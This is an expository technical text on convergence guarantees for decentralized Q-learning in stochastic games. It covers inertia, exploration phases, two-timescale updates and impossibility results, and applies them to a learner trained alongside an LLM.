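Suppose that the cost is 0 in the low-cost state and 8 in the high-cost state when the players' actions match, and 2 higher in either state when they differ. If both players always choose A, their expected discounted cost from the high-cost state is 30. If one of them switched to B in that state, it would fall to 22.7. Both players can learn this from experience. But if both switch, their actions match again, the cost is still 30, and each then learns that it should go back to A. Each switch would have lowered the cost if the other player had kept its policy, but both players changed at the same time.

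### Exploration phases and inertia

Arslan and Yüksel (2015), in *Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games*, prevent such cycles by dividing time into exploration phases. Each player sees the state, its own actions and its own costs, and doesn't need to know that other players exist. In each phase, it does the following:

1. It follows a fixed deterministic policy, except that it picks a random action with a small probability $\rho$.
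2. It runs ordinary Q-learning on the results.
3. At the end of the phase, it lists every policy whose actions all come within a tolerance $\delta$ of the best estimate. If its current policy is on the list, it keeps that policy.
4. Otherwise, it still keeps its current policy with probability $\lambda$, and picks a policy at random from the list with probability $1-\lambda$.

The probability $\lambda$ is the player's inertia. Everyone's policy stays fixed during a phase, so each player faces an ordinary MDP and Q-learning's convergence theorem applies. Without phases, a player's estimates would mix results from several of its partner's policies, as a replay buffer does.

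Phases alone don't stop the cycle, because both players could still switch at the end of every phase. With inertia, sometimes only one of them switches. In the example, this happens with probability $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ at the end of each phase, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ and accurate estimates, the players reach an equilibrium after two phases on average. They then stay there, since neither has a better reply.

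The method also requires the game to be weakly acyclic, which means that from every combination of deterministic policies, some series of best replies leads to a deterministic equilibrium. At each step in the series, one player changes its policy and improves its own result. The game may contain loops of best replies, as long as some other best reply leads out of each loop. With inertia, the players will eventually happen to follow a series that reaches an equilibrium.

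Teams whose members share the same reward and discount factor always meet this condition, because any change that helps one member helps them all and there are finitely many policies. Rock-paper-scissors does not meet it, and neither does the intercom if the LLM is rewarded for turning away frequent callers. In that case, the robot gains from calling when the LLM usually buzzes, but the LLM gains from buzzing only when the robot rarely calls.

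The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The game is finite, discounted and weakly acyclic.
- Some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other.
- The tolerance $\delta$ is positive but smaller than the smallest nonzero difference between the correct values of two actions in the same state, for any deterministic policies of the other players.
- The exploration probability $\rho$ is positive but small enough that the other players' random actions hardly affect these values.

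If every phase is long enough, the players are at an equilibrium with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ in every sufficiently late phase. If the phases grow without limit, this probability approaches 1, and if they grow fast enough, the policies settle permanently on one equilibrium.

In the two-state example, the smallest difference between action values is about 1.9, so a tolerance of 0.5 is safe. In a real system, engineers would have to guess a tolerance, because calculating its limit requires knowing the game.

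Arslan and Yüksel tested the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the state signals, with 70% accuracy, whether both players cooperated in the last round. The table shows how often the players were at an equilibrium over 1,000 policy updates, averaged over all 16 starting points.

| Steps per phase | Share of phases at an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 78% |
| 100 | 93% |
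| 1,000 | 99.4% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% |

The game has two equilibria. In one, both players cooperate when the signal is good and defect otherwise, and in the other they always defect. Both count as successes here, and the theorem doesn't predict which one the players will reach.

### How many phases, and how long?

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games*, calculate how much experience is enough. Let $|\Pi_j|$ be the number of deterministic policies available to player $j$, and let $L$ be the largest number of best replies needed to reach an equilibrium. If the players always identify their best replies correctly, the chance of reaching an equilibrium within $L$ phases is at least

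$$\left(\min_j \frac{1-\lambda_j}{|\Pi_j|}\prod_{i\neq j}\lambda_i\right)^{L}.$$

In the two-state game, $L = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the formula gives $0.5 \times 0.5 / 4 = 0.0625$, while the true chance is 0.5. The bound gets much worse as the game grows. With ten states and three actions, each player has 59,049 policies. Even if one best reply is always enough, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of equilibrium only after about 700,000 phases.

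Leaving out a constant, logarithms and a term for how quickly the game forgets its starting state, the required length of each phase grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\mu_{\min}$ is the share of time that a player spends on its rarest state-action pair and $\varepsilon$ is the required accuracy. With $\mu_{\min} = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is a billion steps. Phases this long are sufficient but may be far longer than necessary, since 100 steps were usually enough in the prisoner's dilemma.

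The number of policies is the bigger obstacle for an LLM, which can respond to each state with any text. Engineers could reduce this number by freezing the LLM, writing a few prompts for it, and letting a Q-learner choose a prompt in each state. The prompts become the second player's actions, and the LLM's random answers become part of the transition kernel. With four prompts and two states, the second player has only 16 policies. The theorem then applies in full if the game is weakly acyclic and the LLM carries no hidden memory between steps.

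### Phases without a shared clock

Arslan and Yüksel's proof requires all players to start and end their phases together, but an engineer who trains a robot may not control when someone else retrains the LLM. Yongacoglu and colleagues instead let each player choose its own phase lengths, as long as every phase lasts between $T$ and $RT$ steps for some fixed ratio $R$.

A player's partner may now change policy during the player's phase. Estimates adjust slowly to such a change when step sizes decrease, so the 2023 algorithm uses a constant step size. With the step size of 0.08 used in the simulations, an old estimate keeps less than 2% of its weight after 50 updates.

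Inertia can now also give players time to correct their estimates before anyone acts on them. The proof divides time into active periods, in which players may change their policies, and quiet periods of at least $T/N$ steps, where $N$ is the number of players. Each player has at most $R+1$ chances to change in an active period, and the players get enough time if inertia keeps everyone's policy the same at all of these chances. The proof only requires the probability of this to be positive. With two players, $R = 3$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, it is $0.2^8$, or about three in a million, if both would otherwise change every time.

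The other assumptions are the same as before, and the players' random choices must also be independent of each other. Then, if the step sizes are small enough and the phases are long enough, the players are at an equilibrium with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ at every sufficiently late time. This is weaker than the strongest result for shared phases, because the estimates never stop fluctuating and the players may occasionally leave an equilibrium.

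In 500 simulations of the two-state game, with phases of 5,000 to 15,000 steps, the share of runs at an equilibrium rose from 26.4% at the start to 62.0% after 10,000 steps and 98.4% after 40,000. Each player had completed only about four phases by then, so the method worked much faster than the proof suggests.

The shortest phase that the theorem allows depends on the ratio $R$, which can be large when one learner is an LLM. If the robot revises its policy every hour and someone retrains the LLM every month, $R$ is at least 700. The assumption prevents one player from changing so often that the other never gets a stable period to learn from.

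### Two speeds

Two-timescale learning takes the opposite approach and makes the speeds as different as possible. Let $x$ be the quantities that change quickly and $y$ those that change slowly:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha_n\,[f(x_n,y_n)+\text{noise}], \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n + \beta_n\,[g(x_n,y_n)+\text{noise}].$$

The ratio of the slow step size to the fast one, $\beta_n/\alpha_n$, must tend to zero. For every fixed value of the slow variable $y$, the fast variable $x$ must converge to a unique limit $x^*(y)$ that varies smoothly with $y$. Then $x$ stays close to $x^*(y)$, and $y$ changes almost as if $x$ always equaled $x^*(y)$. The slow process with $x = x^*(y)$ must also converge, which the step-size ratio doesn't ensure. The standard theory also requires $x$ and $y$ to stay bounded and the noise to average out.

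With $\alpha_n = n^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_n = n^{-1}$, the ratio $\beta_n/\alpha_n$ is 6% after 1,000 updates and 0.4% after a million. If the LLM's step size is always half the learner's, the ratio never falls and the theory doesn't apply.

A Q-learner that keeps exploring meets part of the uniqueness condition automatically, because every fixed LLM policy has a single table $Q^*$. But the learner's best policy may not be unique, and the delivery robot's switches abruptly when the LLM's chance of buzzing crosses one half. The robot can avoid this jump by choosing the door with probability

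$$\theta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Q(\text{door})-Q(\text{sort}))/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ controls how gradually it switches. With $\tau = 0.2$, it tries the door on 2% of its decisions outside when the LLM buzzes a quarter of the time, half of them when the LLM buzzes half of the time, and 95% when it buzzes three quarters of the time.

Suppose engineers again retrain the LLM towards a buzzing probability of $0.75 - 0.5\theta$. Full retraining still makes the robot and the LLM swing between two extremes. But if each retraining moves the LLM only 1% of the way to that target, and the robot relearns its values before the next one, both settle at one half.

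*Decentralized Q-Learning in Zero-sum Markov Games* (Sayin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) has each player learn at two speeds, instead of having one player learn fast and the other slowly. The games have two players, and one's gain is always the other's loss. Each player keeps a fast estimate of the value of each of its own actions and a slow estimate of the value of each state. The update target for an action uses the slow estimate of the next state's value instead of the maximum of the fast action estimates in that state. Because the slow estimates hardly change, the players in effect repeat a one-shot zero-sum game with fixed payoffs in each state, and this kind of learning converges in such games.

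The proof assumes that the game is finite and discounted, and that both players follow the algorithm. They choose actions with a smoothed rule like the robot's, where the temperature falls slowly. Both step sizes tend to zero, but each has an infinite sum. Players update only the state they are in, so the slow step sizes must shrink faster than the ratio condition alone requires. The choices $n^{-0.6}$ and $n^{-1}$, with $n$ counting visits to each state, are sufficient. The result then depends on the final temperature:

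- If the temperature falls to a small positive number $\varepsilon$, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other, the state values end up close to the equilibrium values.
- If it falls to zero slowly enough, the state values converge exactly. But every state must then have a positive chance of occurring within a fixed number of steps, whatever the players do.

In one simulated game with $\gamma = 0.6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0002$, values can be as high as 2.5, and the error bound is about 0.007 at its tightest. The guarantee for policies applies to a weighted average of the policies each player has used. This average comes close to an equilibrium even if the current policy doesn't.

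No ordinary LLM follows this algorithm. But Sayin and colleagues also prove that if an opponent's policy approaches a fixed policy that gives every action a positive probability, the player's value estimates approach those of a best reply. An opposing LLM could meet this condition if its updates eventually died out.

### A slow LLM or a slow learner?

If the LLM updates more slowly than the learner, the learner always faces a nearly fixed induced MDP, so it can use ordinary Q-learning and most of its recent data stay valid. This schedule also saves compute, because retraining an LLM takes far more of it than updating a table.

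If the learner updates more slowly than the LLM, the LLM has to finish adapting to each learner policy before that policy changes much. The theory would then require fine-tuning to always produce the same LLM policy for a given learner policy. But fine-tuning depends on the starting weights and on random samples, so two runs may well give different results, and no theorem guarantees a unique limit.

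A slow learner may gain an advantage by comparing whole policies after the LLM has adapted to each. It can then account for the LLM's reaction and look for a performatively optimal policy, which is worth 4.19 to the robot instead of 4. Economists call the first mover here a Stackelberg leader. Ordinary Q-learning doesn't find the performatively optimal policy, however slowly it runs, because it treats the LLM's current behaviour as fixed.

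When one player learns faster than the other, a guarantee may also cover only one of them. Yongacoglu and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich for two-player zero-sum games, in which only the player trying to minimise the payoff has a performance guarantee.

An LLM's weights may also change once a month while the notes in its prompt change at every step, as in the pricing experiments. Slow retraining then doesn't make the LLM a slow player unless engineers clear the notes or show them to the learner.

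### Opponents that no learner can handle quickly

Without such a schedule, learning can take an impractically long time. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) studies games in which each episode lasts $H$ steps and the learner sees the opponent's actions but not its policy. The paper measures regret over $K$ episodes, which is how much less reward the learner collects than the best fixed policy would have collected against the same opponents. That fixed policy can depend only on the current state and step.

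In one of their games, the opponent has $H$ policies, each depending only on the state and the step, and picks one at random for every episode. The learner doesn't know what these policies are. The number of states and actions grows only in proportion to $H$, but every learner's regret is at least of order

$$\frac{\min(K,2^H)}{H}.$$

For episodes of 30 steps, the average loss per episode may therefore not shrink until the learner has played about a billion episodes. An LLM provider could create this problem by sending each episode to a randomly chosen version of its model, even if the versions and their probabilities never changed.

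Freezing the opponent doesn't help if the opponent has a memory. Liu and colleagues prove a bound of order $\min(K,2^H)$ for a game of constant size and a single fixed opponent that remembers the episode. For example, the LLM on the intercom might open the door only after a particular sequence of 30 long and short rings. A fixed list of actions opens the door, but the robot gets no hint until it has the whole sequence right, and there are about a billion possible sequences.

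These worst cases don't rule out convergence, since a Q-learner's estimates can settle even when the resulting policy is poor. The regret can grow as slowly as $\sqrt{K}$ if the opponent reveals its complete policy after each episode, which for an LLM would mean its action probabilities in every state. Even then, finding a good policy can take too much computing time.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) uses a stricter measure that also accounts for how the opponent would have reacted to a different policy. Learning is again hard in general if the opponent has unlimited memory or changes how it reacts over time. It can be hard even against an opponent with a short memory and a fixed way of reacting, if the learner has exponentially many policies to choose from.

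### No known rule works in every game

Other negative results depend on the game. Arslan and Yüksel cite a proof that independent Q-learners can oscillate forever in Shapley's game, a relative of rock-paper-scissors in which the players' interests aren't completely opposed. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) studies learning rules that don't use the other players' payoffs. It presents two games with different networks of players, each with an equilibrium in which every player gives every action a positive probability. If a rule returns to the equilibrium of one game after a small disturbance, it can't do so in the other.

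*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) reports an impossibility result for game dynamics that also covers approximate equilibria. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) explain that an earlier theorem of this kind is limited because it relies on a three-by-three game with an exact numerical coincidence and on a demanding definition of convergence. Under a simpler definition, players can converge in every game by choosing an equilibrium and moving straight towards it. But they would first have to find the equilibrium, and no known algorithm can do that efficiently in general.

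Biggar and colleagues conjecture that every rule that works in all games has this problem. They conjecture that if players could compute each step of such a rule efficiently, there would also be an efficient algorithm for finding equilibria, and most researchers doubt that one exists. They prove versions of this claim for two families of rules, and for all rules with an efficiently computable measure of progress. The general case was still open in February 2026. Engineers therefore need to know what kind of game the learner and the LLM are playing before they choose a schedule.

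### Applying the schedules to an LLM

The table translates the main assumptions into requirements on the LLM and its training.

| Assumption | Requirement | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy during a phase | Same weights, instructions and sampling settings for a known period, with no hidden memory | A provider may change a hosted model without notice |
| Finite set of policies | A short list of prompts or actions for each state | The list may leave out the best response |
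| Inertia | Sometimes keep the old version even if a new one looks better | Developers normally deploy the better version |
| Accurate best replies | Each new version is close to optimal against the learner's current policy | Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee this |
| Similar phase lengths | A known limit on the ratio between the longest and shortest phases | LLMs usually change much less often than learners |
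| Two timescales | LLM updates that become negligible compared with the learner's | The LLM must eventually almost stop learning |
| Weakly acyclic game | For example, the same reward and discount factor for both | The LLM's training may reward something else |

Different theorems cover learners that update in phases of similar length and learners that update at very different speeds, so engineers have to choose one approach. Phases are the natural choice for a robot and an LLM that share a reward. If their interests conflict, updating the LLM slowly is more promising, although the theory still requires the slow process to converge.

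Existing systems contain parts of these schedules. GenEnv updates its simulator and its agent in turn, so the simulator's weights stay fixed while the agent attempts each batch of tasks. But GenEnv has no inertia, the agent has little time to approach a best reply in ten rounds, and the ratio of the two learning rates never falls. The 2026 experiments that froze an LLM's reward weights in phases were similar, but the LLM itself didn't learn.

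The two-state game would make a first test that takes only two LLM calls per phase. At the start of each phase, a program could ask an LLM to choose an action for each state, then play those actions against a Q-learner for 5,000 steps, with occasional random moves. After the phase, the program would show the LLM its average costs, let it revise its choices, and apply inertia with a random draw.

The test should measure the probability $p$ per phase that the pair enters an equilibrium and the probability $q$ per phase that it leaves one, since the convergence proofs depend on the ratio of the two. In the long run, the pair spends a share $p/(p+q)$ of phases at an equilibrium. If $p = 0.5$ and the LLM disturbs an equilibrium in 2% of phases ($q = 0.02$), the pair would be at one 96% of the time. At 10%, the share would fall to 83%.
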